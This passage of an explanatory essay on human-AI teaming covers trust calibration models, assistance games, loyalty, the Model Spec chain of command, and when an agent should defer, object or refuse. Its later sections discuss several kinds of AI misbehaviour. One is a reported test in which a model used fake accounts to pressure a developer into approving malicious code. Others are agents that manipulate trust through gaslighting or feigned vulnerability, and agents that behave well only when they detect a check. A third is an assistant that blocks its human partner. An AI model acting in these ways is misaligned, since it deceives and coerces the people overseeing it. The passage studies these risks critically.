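Better calibration does not always improve results. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites conflicting experiments on this and suggests, as an explanation, that calibration makes no difference when a person and a machine do well and badly on the same cases. If the analyst were also right on 80 per cent of routine pairs and 50 per cent of exceptions, every policy in the table would give 71 per cent. It can make sense to rely on a machine that is worse than the person if that frees the person for something more important.

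### How trust changes with experience

Since the late 1990s, Catholijn Jonker, Jan Treur and others have modelled trust as something that each new experience changes. A simple rule of this kind is:

new trust = old trust + rate × (experience − old trust)

Experience is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and the rate sets how fast trust changes. The self-organising map in the Galois design is updated with the same arithmetic. Jonker and Schalken (2004), in *Human Experiments in Trust Dynamics*, tested the assumptions behind such models on 238 people, when most of those assumptions rested on intuition and common sense.

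Failures usually lower trust more than successes raise it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which people rated their trust in a pump after each of 60 trials. Their trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable but dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40. The rule can represent this with a rate of 0.1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. Trust of 0.70 then falls to 0.49 after one failure and takes five successes to return to about 0.70.

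Over many cases, trust under this rule settles around:

settled trust = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.3(1 − p))

Here *p* is how often the agent is right. In the example, *p* is 0.71 and trust settles at about 0.45. An analyst who read 0.45 as the agent's accuracy would stop using the agent, since they expect to be right 65 per cent of the time alone, and would make 60 fewer correct decisions. With equal rates for success and failure, trust would settle around 0.71. The analyst needs separate tallies for routine pairs and exceptions, which would settle around 0.8 and 0.5.

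Giving failures extra weight can be rational, because merging two patients' records may do far more harm than leaving a duplicate in place. That difference in harm is a reason to demand higher accuracy before relying on the agent, but the analyst can do this without underestimating how often the agent is right.

Trust also tends to stabilise as people gain experience with the same machine. Guo and Yang, whose work *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) summarises, represent trust with a Beta distribution, a range of plausible values that narrows as good and bad experiences accumulate. Its average, if each experience has equal weight, is:

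average trust = good experiences / (good + bad experiences)

One more failure lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.64 after 7 good and 3 bad experiences, but only to 0.69 after 70 good and 30 bad ones.

An agent's track record can mislead if the agent changes. Suppose it was right on 160 of its first 200 merges, and then a new model replaces the old one and is right only half the time. After 20 more merges, the combined record is still 170 out of 220, or 77 per cent. The hospital should start a new tally when it changes the model, or at least give recent cases more weight.

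People also bring expectations with them. According to *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020), a 2017 model by Akash and colleagues includes both a person's accumulated trust and a bias in their expectations. Two analysts who watch the same merge fail may therefore react differently if one has had months of good results or never expected much.

Trust partly determines what people experience, which these models don't account for. An analyst who stops using the agent sees no evidence that it has improved. One who accepts everything sees few of its errors, so their trust keeps growing. Lee and See think this loop explains why a small difference in initial trust can lead one person to rely on a machine completely and another to abandon it. The hospital could break the loop by having someone check a random 20 of every 200 merges, however well the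 agent has been doing. Checking only suspicious-looking merges would make the agent seem worse than it is.

### Relationship equity

Counting successes and failures leaves out how partners treat each other. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) propose that partners also build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows with helpful or considerate acts and shrinks with harmful or hostile ones.

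The idea comes from research on couples by the psychologist John Gottman and his colleagues, who plotted the running total of positive minus negative expressions during a conversation. The line kept rising for some couples and fell for others. Couples who showed a surplus of positive behaviour tended to have better outcomes, and later studies found that a similar ratio of positive to negative behaviour predicted how well teams performed.

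de Visser and colleagues expect past goodwill to affect how people interpret a new mistake. With a large surplus, an error may hardly matter, while with a deficit a small one may do lasting damage. They also predict that partners with little equity will use more formal agreements, such as a rule that the analyst must approve every merge, and that partners with more equity will work informally.

The theory fits familiar experience with colleagues, but goodwill and competence are different reasons to trust someone. An agent that is always polite and remembers the analyst's holiday could accumulate equity without getting any better at telling a father from a son. If that equity made the analyst more forgiving of wrong merges, calibration would get worse. The model treats ability, integrity and benevolence as parts of trustworthiness, and predicts that well-calibrated trust will increase equity.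 But de Visser and colleagues left open how to measure trust and wrote that the model was not yet ready to run as software. A hospital using the model would be wise to record the agent's accuracy separately from how people feel about the agent.

### Predicting when trust will be misplaced

In the same theory, a machine tries to predict when it will violate its partner's trust by performing differently from what the partner expects. The four possible results take their names from signal detection, the study of how people and instruments distinguish a signal from noise.

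| Result | Did the machine expect a violation? | Did one occur? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | The machine has already lowered expectations, and can refer back to its warning |
| False alarm | Yes | No | The machine has undersold itself, and repeated false alarms may reduce trust |
| Miss | No | Yes | The machine needs to repair trust |
| Correct rejection | No | No | Nothing in particular, though general openness helps |

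A success can also be a violation. If the agent merges two difficult records correctly by luck, the analyst may conclude that it is good at difficult records. De Visser and colleagues propose that the machine then lower the analyst's trust, which they call trust dampening. Trust repair aims to raise trust, through methods such as apologies, explanations and promises to improve.

An evaluation of an agent's warnings has to count hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. If 20 of 100 merges contained errors, an agent that warned about every merge would score 20 hits and no misses, but its 80 false alarms would make the warnings useless.

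The Galois researchers built on this scheme. Their machine co-performer estimates a pilot's trust from the pilot's behaviour, self-reports and bets, such as points staked on how well the machine will do. It uses a modified version of Akash's model to calculate what that trust should be, then classifies its predictions of performance as hits, false alarms, misses or correct rejections.

Dey and colleagues added a way for the machine to report in a review whether joint training improved a skill and whether it had predicted the result. They also used the classification to set what they call the machine's "mood state", which determines the subjects and wording of the review.

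Suppose the machine predicted that it would keep clear of a balloon but came too close. It might start the review with balloons, report the error and propose more practice. If the next exercises bring no improvement, its prediction about training was also wrong, and it should tell the pilot that too. Choosing subjects this way could make a review much more useful, because the worst surprises come first. The machine's choice of wording is more troubling, because it is meant to move the pilot's trust towards a target the machine has set.

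### What people do over repeated work

In their review *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) found that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people overestimate them at first, whereas trust tends to grow in all-human teams. The decline may bring trust closer to the system's actual reliability, as when trust in a system that is right 75 per cent of the time falls from 95 to 75 per cent. Schmutz and colleagues, however, count the decline among the things that impair teamwork.

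Trust doesn't always decline either. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues describe an early study of people working with unmanned vehicles, in which trust rose with experience even though the robot made many mistakes. They also describe an experiment that measured how often people checked a machine's work. Participants supervised four drones that gave recommendations. In one version, the first drone was right 70 per cent of the time and the other three were always right.

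Participants who received feedback on the drones' reliability trusted the faulty drone least, as they should have. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than people did when all four were perfect. In older experiments covered by Lee and See's review, however, a fault in one automatic controller didn't change trust in similar controllers. People can evidently judge each system separately, but the hospital shouldn't assume that they will. After a run of bad merges, the analyst may start rechecking the agent's catalogue of tables, even though the catalogue is good.

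More recently, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment with 240 people. Each person did ten trials in each of three areas: grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. In each trial, they saw an AI system's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the system was to be right in future. This produced 7,200 ratings.

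The reanalysis compares those ratings with what a consistent learner would believe:

belief = (S × starting belief + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

S is the number of past cases the starting belief counts as. Someone who starts at 90 per cent with an S of 10, then sees six successes and four failures, should end at (9 + 6) / 20, or 75 per cent.

67.3 per cent of people's ratings did not move at all, and those that did moved about 95 per cent as far as this formula required. The average movement, about half of what the formula required, therefore gives a poor picture of what people did. The more a result differed from what someone expected, the more likely their rating was to change.

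Biswas and colleagues warn that people whose ratings did not change may still have learned something, but rounded a slight change of mind to the same number or grown tired of moving the slider. They also warn that the 95 per cent figure covers only ratings that changed, so it does not estimate how well people learn. Unchanged ratings are a problem for the Galois design, which uses self-reports as one of its measures. If a pilot gives the same rating after two failures in a row, the machine cannot distinguish stubborn overtrust from a habit of choosing round numbers.

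The experiment also differs greatly from supervising an agent. Participants found out immediately whether each answer was right, while the analyst might learn of a bad merge weeks later or never. Participants also rated their beliefs rather than deciding how thoroughly to inspect finished work. Chen and colleagues describe a programmer who relies on a coding assistant, becomes cautious after some bad output, and then relaxes again as it proves reliable. The pattern is plausible, but they offer it as an illustration. To measure it, researchers would need to record over months which of an agent's changes people open, how long they spend on them, and how many known errors they catch.

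Older research on automation gives some reason to expect that people will come to check AI systems too little. People who monitored a highly reliable automatic system alongside other tasks often missed its failures, but they caught almost all of them when monitoring was their only task. Experienced pilots did no better than novices. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary on military AI, Pfaff (2026) repeats the philosopher John Zerilli's argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stay alert when a system is unreliable.

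A worse agent wouldn't necessarily make the hospital safer, because people would also have more errors to catch. An easier remedy would be for the analyst to merge a few dozen records by hand every week or so. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, the system returned engine monitoring to the participants for ten minutes, and afterwards they were substantially better at noticing when the automation failed.

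### When calibration becomes manipulation

The main objection to a machine that manages its partner's trust is that it can use much the same skills to manipulate people. If it can detect when a pilot trusts it too little and predict which words will raise that trust, it can use them whether or not it deserves more trust.

De Visser and colleagues' 2020 list of ways that might repair trust includes apologies and explanations, but also denying fault, blaming someone else, playing down an error, and "gas-lighting", which they define as stating that no error occurred. They do not recommend every method on the list, and they assume that partners are sincere and benevolent. But a program that learned from experience which messages raised trust could learn to use the dishonest ones unless its designers ruled them out.

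Dey and colleagues also want the machine to communicate in an "emotionally vulnerable" way during reviews. The idea comes from research on human teams, which tend to work better when members can admit weakness to each other. A person who admits weakness takes a risk, but a machine has no stake in the result, so its display of vulnerability may lead the pilot to trust it more than is warranted. The machine could give the pilot the same information by stating plainly that it often misjudges balloons at dusk.

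It would be unwise to assume that AI systems are too clumsy to do harm by what they say to their supervisors in a review. De Visser, Momen and colleagues cite research reviews finding that attempts at repair, dampening and explanation do not always work, but these mostly concern earlier machines with limited language. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. However, winning a donation is different from changing how closely an analyst checks records.

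Manipulation can happen without anyone intending it. Chen and colleagues point out that training often rewards a model for responses that people prefer at the time but that may increase overreliance later. A reassuring answer feels better than a doubtful one. A company that sells an agent also benefits when customers use it more, so the company may correct distrust more quickly than overtrust.

Manipulation can also backfire. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept relying on a capable partner who made occasional mistakes, but quickly withdrew once they inferred that the partner was deceiving them. The National Academies' committee suggests that such suspicion differs from low trust in that a suspicious person actively looks for signs of bad faith. If the analyst discovered that the agent chose its apologies to keep their approval high, greater accuracy might do little to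 restore their trust.

### Showing evidence or adjusting tone

Suppose the analyst has begun to reject good merges. The agent could write warmly that the two of them have come a long way and that it feels confident about this batch, or it could report that the random checks found it right on 160 of 200 routine pairs and 20 of 40 pairs with a shared address.

Both messages may increase the analyst's trust. The warm message would do so even if the agent were getting worse, and it encourages the analyst to accept every kind of merge. The record shows which merges are routine enough to accept and which the analyst should look at. Lee and See recommend this approach, advising designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust" and to show how past performance depends on the situation.

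An agent's message is stronger evidence of whether a merge is right the more its frequency differs between right and wrong merges. A confident tone that accompanies every merge is therefore no evidence. Suppose the agent is right 71 per cent of the time, and marks as doubtful 60 per cent of its wrong merges and 10 per cent of its right ones. Of 1,000 merges, it would mark 174 wrong ones and 71 right ones, so about 71 per cent of the marked merges would be wrong, compared with about 15 per cent of the unmarked ones. The analyst could then focus on checking the marked merges.

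Tone can carry the same information if it varies with reliability. "Definitely" and "possibly" are useful if the agent is right far more often when it says "definitely" than when it says "possibly". Lee and See describe an experiment in which the display used brightness to show how reliable each source was, and people gave more weight to the more reliable sources. People can read such signals faster than a table of percentages, which matters to a pilot with seconds to decide.

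Records can mislead too. Twenty correct out of 40 is consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent, so the agent should show the number of cases as well as the percentage. The agent could also inflate its accuracy by choosing which cases to count, which is another reason for the hospital to pick the checks at random and keep the results where the agent can't edit them.

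Some work has no track record on which to base trust. Pfaff argues that reliability is a poor basis for trusting plans and predictions, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have been lucky. An agent can be honest about a plan by showing its assumptions and what would change its recommendation. Presenting a percentage as though it had tested the plan a hundred times would be dishonest.

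An agent that calibrates trust honestly would apply the same standard whether the truth raised or lowered trust, so if it points out that a failure was unlucky, it must also point out when a success was lucky. The people it works with should know that it estimates their trust, and they should be able to see the estimate, correct it, and turn estimation off without losing the record of the agent's accuracy. The agent should never use a false statement or invented emotion to change trust, even towards the right level, because the analyst could then no longer treat its statements as evidence.

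The hospital could test whether this works by planting merges with known answers and recording which ones the analyst accepts.

| Invented results | Right merges accepted | Wrong merges accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| After a warmer tone | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| After showing the record | 85% | 30% | 55 points |

A survey might show that the warmer tone raised trust the most, but the planted merges would show that it also made the analyst worse at telling good work from bad.

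## Whose objectives does an AI teammate serve?

The hospital's analyst could know exactly how often the agent merges records correctly and still not know whose objectives it would put first in a conflict. The analyst, the hospital and the company that built the agent may all want different things. Even an agent that works for only one person cannot directly observe what that person wants.

### The assistance game

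*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this difficulty as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot has to learn this as they play. Fern and colleagues published a similar model in 2014, and researchers now call both assistance games.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to improve on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm watches a person and infers what they are trying to achieve. They saw two flaws in it. First, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning could learn to get coffee for itself, when it should learn to help the person get coffee. Second, the method assumes that the person makes coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot watches, which is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would explain the steps and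 show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot would ask what the buttons do.

The game has these elements:

| Symbol | Meaning | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Which records are in which database |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the person and to the robot | The analyst can answer or correct. The agent can ask, load or merge |
| T | The chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A load may succeed or fail |
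| Θ | The possible preferences. Only the person sees the actual one, θ | Keep cancelled appointments, or leave them out |
| R | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | How useful the database is to the analyst |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and preference, which both players know | The agent's first guess |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count | How much next week matters today |

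The players try to make the expected total as large as possible:

total = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. The robot can therefore discard the history, but it has to keep a probability for each possible preference rather than a single guess.

They also proved that people sometimes do best by teaching the robot. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples, and making two would earn 1.02, compared with 1 for making one of each. But a robot that saw two staples would infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each,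 worth 50. Making one of each therefore earns the person 0.02 less at first but 4.1 more from the robot's items.

An analyst who understood how the agent learns might do something similar and work through one awkward pair of records with it before clearing ten easy ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster way of solving the game, which let researchers study larger versions. The simulated people again taught the robot, which treated their actions as lessons.

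Economists study a related problem between employers and employees, who have their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because anyone who could write down the right reward could program it into the machine. This is true in their game, which defines the robot's reward as the person's. But an actual agent gets its objectives from training, and the company that trains it has its own interests.

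### Why an assistant asks too little

Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that the analyst wants to keep cancelled appointments. Acting on the right preference earns 10 points, acting on the wrong one loses 5, and asking loses 1. Nobody will notice a mistake until the project ends.

If the agent guesses, its expected score is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5, or 9.25 points. If it asks, it gets 10 − 1, or 9. The answer raises the expected score by 0.75 points, which is less than the one point lost by asking, so an assistant that considers the job in isolation is right not to ask.

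| | One task | Two tasks that need the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 9.25 | 18.5 |
| Ask once | 9 | 19 |

With two tasks, such as the test copy and the final load, the same answer gains 1.5 points and still costs 1. An agent that considers the whole project should therefore ask, although it is no less certain than the assistant and the question is no cheaper. In general, asking pays when:

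number of tasks × chance of being wrong × 15 > 1

The 15 is the difference between a right action and a wrong one. On a single task, the agent should ask only if it is less than about 93 per cent sure, but over ten tasks that threshold rises to about 99 per cent. If the agent were 99 per cent sure and had only two tasks, it should not ask, because the answer would gain only 0.3.

The result depends on when the analyst notices mistakes. If the analyst would spot a wrong guess after the test copy and correct it without further loss, asking first would save only the 0.75 from that task. The result also depends on whether the answer applies to both tasks. If there were less than a one-in-three chance that it applied to the final load, asking would again lose more than it gained. An agent that forgets the answer has to ask twice.

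### Training an agent for the whole job

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of single replies. Chen and colleagues contrast the two objectives formally. The usual one is to maximise the average rating of an output *y* for a prompt *x*:

average of r(x, y)

Their alternative adds up rewards over a whole interaction, where each reward depends on what both the person and the AI system do and on everything that came before:

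average of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

A clarifying question may receive a poor rating as a single reply but raise the total rating across replies. Chen and colleagues present training for that total mainly as a research agenda, but other researchers have already trained systems this way.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies assistance games to the building game Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both earn a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

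A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. One part of its network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts the person's next action. The system then searches through possible moves, much as a chess program does.

The researchers also needed a simulated person to train with. They recorded five people building houses, in 18 sessions altogether, and found that simply imitating them produced a builder that was too slow. A program that combined imitation with planning matched real people's pace. With that simulated builder, they compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways closer to today's coding tools and chatbots:

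| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Trained to predict what people do next | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

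This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn a partner's goal by working alongside them. But the goal was a finished blueprint, and researchers had also fixed the preferences in advance in the Galois commander's-intent test, whereas the hospital's staff are still working out what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with a system fully trained on human ratings, as chatbots are, because that method does not fit the game easily.

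In one variation on the failed algorithm, they rewarded the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. An agent could therefore have the right goal for the house and still work against its human teammate.

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating messages as moves in the game and hiding a description of the task from the assistant. A coding assistant could be rewarded for passing tests that neither it nor the user has seen. Unlike an assistant trained on the user's approval, it would then be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user would never notice.

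### Rewarding a question for what it leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small language model to consider how a conversation would continue. For each possible reply, another language model played the user for a few more turns. The reply's value was the average, over these simulated conversations, of:

task success − penalty for length + score for engagement

In one conversation, a user requested a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM's first reply was a question about such details. When the researchers scored only the immediate reply for helpfulness, the program scored higher, even though it was longer and wrong. The question scored much higher only when they looked two or three turns ahead. Looking ahead also matters in the hospital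 example, where one answer has to serve more than one task.

Wu and colleagues report that task performance rose by an average of 18.5 per cent compared with the same model instructed to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest. Accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent, and the share of working programs from 11 to 13 per cent.

CollabLLM got only partly better at judging when to ask for clarification. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it also failed to give a direct answer to 28 per cent of the clear questions, up from about 10 per cent. If answering a question takes the user time or effort, this offsets some of the benefit.

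In a study of 201 people writing short documents, CollabLLM users were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time than users of the original model. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". A CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information. An agent that asks questions over a long project therefore needs a reliable memory as well as training.

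The reward also includes an engagement score, which another language model assigns. Users may enjoy an engaging conversation without getting what they want from the work. If a company gave engagement more weight, the model would count as a good collaborator by a measure its users had not chosen.

### Partners who change the suggestion

An agent also has to consider what its partners will do with its advice. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026) argues that common training methods ignore this. The paper uses a puzzle in which a group sees four cards, D, A, 4 and 7, and has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The group should turn over only A and 7, because nothing behind the D or the 4 could break the rule.

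An agent might suggest turning over an odd number without adding that the 4 should stay where it is. The group could accept the advice and turn over A, 7 and 4. The suggestion was correct, but what the group made of it was not. Nath and colleagues represent this by adding up every way in which an action can come about:

chance of an action = sum over suggestions of (chance of the suggestion × chance that partners turn it into that action)

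Suppose a short hint leads the group to the right cards 60 per cent of the time, and a longer one that rules out the 4 works 90 per cent of the time. If the right answer earns 10 points and the extra words lose a point, the short hint is worth 6 points on average and the longer one 8. An agent trained as though partners followed every hint perfectly would value the short hint at 10 and the longer one at 9, and so choose the short one. Nath and colleagues prove that several popular preference-training methods give the best policy only when nobody modifies the agent's actions.

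To test the idea, they trained small models to interrupt a group's discussion with questions that would make it reconsider. Separate copies of an OpenAI model played the group. In one condition, these simulated partners were told to acknowledge the agent's interventions but not to act on them. Groups solved 52.6 per cent of the puzzles when the agent was trained with a method the laboratory designed for such interruptions, and 42.8 per cent when it was trained with DPO, a common method of training on preferences.

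The results support training agents specifically for group discussion, but they support the explanation less strongly. Groups with the DPO agent did about as well when partners ignored its advice (42.8 per cent) as when they were free to follow it (41.8 per cent). A score that gives partial credit did fall, from 83.1 to 79.4 per cent.

In another task, groups had to work out the weights of coloured blocks. When partners were free to follow advice, groups with the DPO agent agreed on more statements than groups with the specialised agent. However, about 17 per cent of the statements they agreed on were wrong, compared with 7 per cent for groups with the specialised agent. An agent that aimed only for agreement would not have served the group. For the longer version of the paper, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025), two people judged the training examples as a small check, but no people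 took part in the group discussions.

### When teammates want different things

An assistance game has one person in it, and the hospital has at least two. Suppose the engineer wants to load two years of appointments because it is quick, and the analyst wants three because the clinics need them. The agent could try to score how much each choice is worth to each of them:

| | Two years | Three years |
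|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 4 |
| Analyst | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 13 |

Three years has the higher total score. But if the engineer realises how the agent decides and claims that three years is worth 0, its total falls to 9 and the agent chooses two years. Adding the scores also makes sense only if a point means the same to both people, which nobody can check.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left games with several people and competing goals to future research, and compared the problem to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people have no reason to misreport what they want. For a small team, it is usually easier to agree beforehand who decides what. The engineer can decide when the load runs, and the analyst can decide what the reports need. If the two decisions conflict, as they do here, the agent should describe the conflict to both of them and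 to whoever is in charge of the project, instead of working out a compromise alone.

Yurrita and colleagues include a guideline about correcting agents that stray from the team's goals. Correction works only if the team has agreed on its goals. Otherwise, the person who corrects the agent most often may end up setting them.

### Loyalty to the user

A conflict with the company that makes the agent is harder to notice, because the company is not in the conversation. Suppose the test server runs out of space and the agent recommends extra storage from that company. That could be good advice or a sales pitch, and the engineer would struggle to tell which.

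Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, point out that a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser must act in a client's best interests, while nothing required the same of AI systems. They define a loyal system as one whose designers have minimised conflicts of interest, made the remaining ones transparent, and put users' interests first. They discuss several ways to encourage this, from market pressure to strict regulation.

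The definition is useful because people can check part of it without looking inside the model. The hospital can ask whether the supplier earns money from the agent's recommendations and whether the agent discloses this. It can also ask who receives the records of the analyst's work.

But the user could be either the analyst, who types the instructions, or the hospital, which pays for the agent. If managers asked for a report on how quickly the analyst worked, an agent loyal to the hospital would write it, while one loyal to the analyst might object. Robbins and colleagues, who see workplace AI as serving the employer, would expect the agent to write the report.

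Patients never speak to the agent, but they have the most to lose from a bad merge. A lawyer's duty to a client does not include helping the client defraud someone else, and an agent's loyalty needs a similar limit. Aguirre and colleagues therefore want designers to consider loyalty alongside fairness, accountability and privacy.

### OpenAI's order of priorities

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including whose wishes count. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

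Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for instructions to OpenAI's models. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers (the businesses that build products on its models) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* described the same three levels in an earlier version of the Model Spec.

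If the hospital's software supplier had built the agent on an OpenAI model and limited it to proposing deletions, the engineer could not override that limit by asking. OpenAI's own limits would override the supplier's. This arrangement is predictable, and it lets a business offer a product without letting every user change its rules. It cannot by itself settle the dispute over two or three years of appointments, because the engineer and the analyst are both users.

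Within the chain, OpenAI now wants models to look beyond the literal instruction, because it expects that as models take more consequential actions, they will meet situations their instructions don't cover. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend. This resembles the reasoning in an assistance game, where an instruction is evidence of a preference rather than the preference itself.

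A model that follows this order isn't loyal in Aguirre and colleagues' sense, because the user comes last. Some of the rules that take priority over the user's wishes protect other people, such as a rule against helping with crimes. But a company that writes the highest-priority rules could write one that protects its own business. Publishing the rules lets outsiders look for such conflicts of interest, although it doesn't show that the models follow the rules.

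In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not help a model or a reader with hard cases. Conflicts within a team tend to be hard cases because each side usually has a legitimate reason.

### Should a good teammate defer, object or refuse?

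One reason for the agent to defer is that it may be wrong. The engineer may know something that is not in the project's records, and the hospital is accountable for the result. If the agent stops when people tell it to, they can also count on that when they plan. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, notes that the new Model Spec adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

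An assistance game gives the agent another reason to defer, because a correction is evidence about what the person wants. This reason weakens as the agent becomes more certain. An agent that is 70 per cent sure that two records belong to one patient should learn a lot when the analyst rejects the merge, but one that is 99.9 per cent sure may dismiss the rejection as a misclick. Overconfident agents would therefore be the least willing to accept the correction they need. That is a good argument for a fixed rule that the agent cooperates with a stop command, regardless of how likely it thinks it is to be right.

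Deferring silently would waste what the agent knows. If the engineer tells it to load two years of appointments, and the agent knows about the three-year report, it should mention the report before starting. Under the Basic Compact, teammates are expected to correct misunderstandings, and users disliked a model that agreed with everything. Raising an objection takes little time compared with a ten-hour reload.

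But an agent that keeps arguing can wear people down, and a very persuasive agent may win when it shouldn't. A reasonable limit is to raise the objection once, with the evidence, and to raise it again only if something changes. If the engineer still wants two years and has the authority to decide, the agent should load two years and record the disagreement where the analyst will see it.

An agent should refuse an instruction when complying would cause serious harm or when the person has no right to give it. Suppose the engineer is short of space and tells the agent to delete the old database, but deleting it requires approval from the person responsible for the hospital's records. The agent should decline and contact that person. In one sense the agent is still deferring, to the hospital's rules rather than to the engineer. A stronger case of refusal is one where the hospital itself orders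 the agent to alter records and hide a mistake from patients, because the agent would then have to refuse the institution it works for.

The argument against refusal is that an agent can misjudge both harm and authority. The engineer might already have permission in writing to delete the database, and a refusal on the night of the switch could keep clinics closed. An agent that refuses should therefore only decline its own part and explain why. It should leave the engineer free to act and should not sabotage the work or pretend to comply. If it took control to prevent the deletion, people could not correct it when its judgement was bad.

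For most work, a good teammate objects first and then defers, and it refuses only in a few cases that people have largely defined in advance. Before the project begins, the hospital should test how the agent objects, defers and refuses, including whether it stops when told to in the middle of a job it considers important.

### How far shared work reveals a system's objectives

Several months of observing the agent's behaviour give the analyst weaker evidence of its objectives than they may think, because different objectives can produce the same actions. An agent that aims for accurate records and one that aims for the analyst's approval will both merge records carefully when the analyst is checking.

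Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence is worth:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the agent aims for accuracy / chance if it aims for approval)

Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the agent aims only for approval. If the agent would pass every visible check whether or not this is true, the suspicion is still 10 per cent after 500 successful checks. Now suppose the analyst uses checks that the agent cannot anticipate, and an approval-seeking agent would fail each of them 5 per cent of the time. After 50 clean results, the suspicion falls below 1 per cent. If the agent can recognise these checks, passing them no longer lowers the suspicion.

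Evaluators of the most capable models now face this problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being tested.

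One incident of bad behaviour can reveal far more about how a model may act than a long run of good behaviour. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic uses experience with its earlier models as one of several arguments that its current ones are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment across all situations. It acknowledges that this case is limited because models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may have harmful tendencies that appear only in particular contexts.

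METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than the success of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

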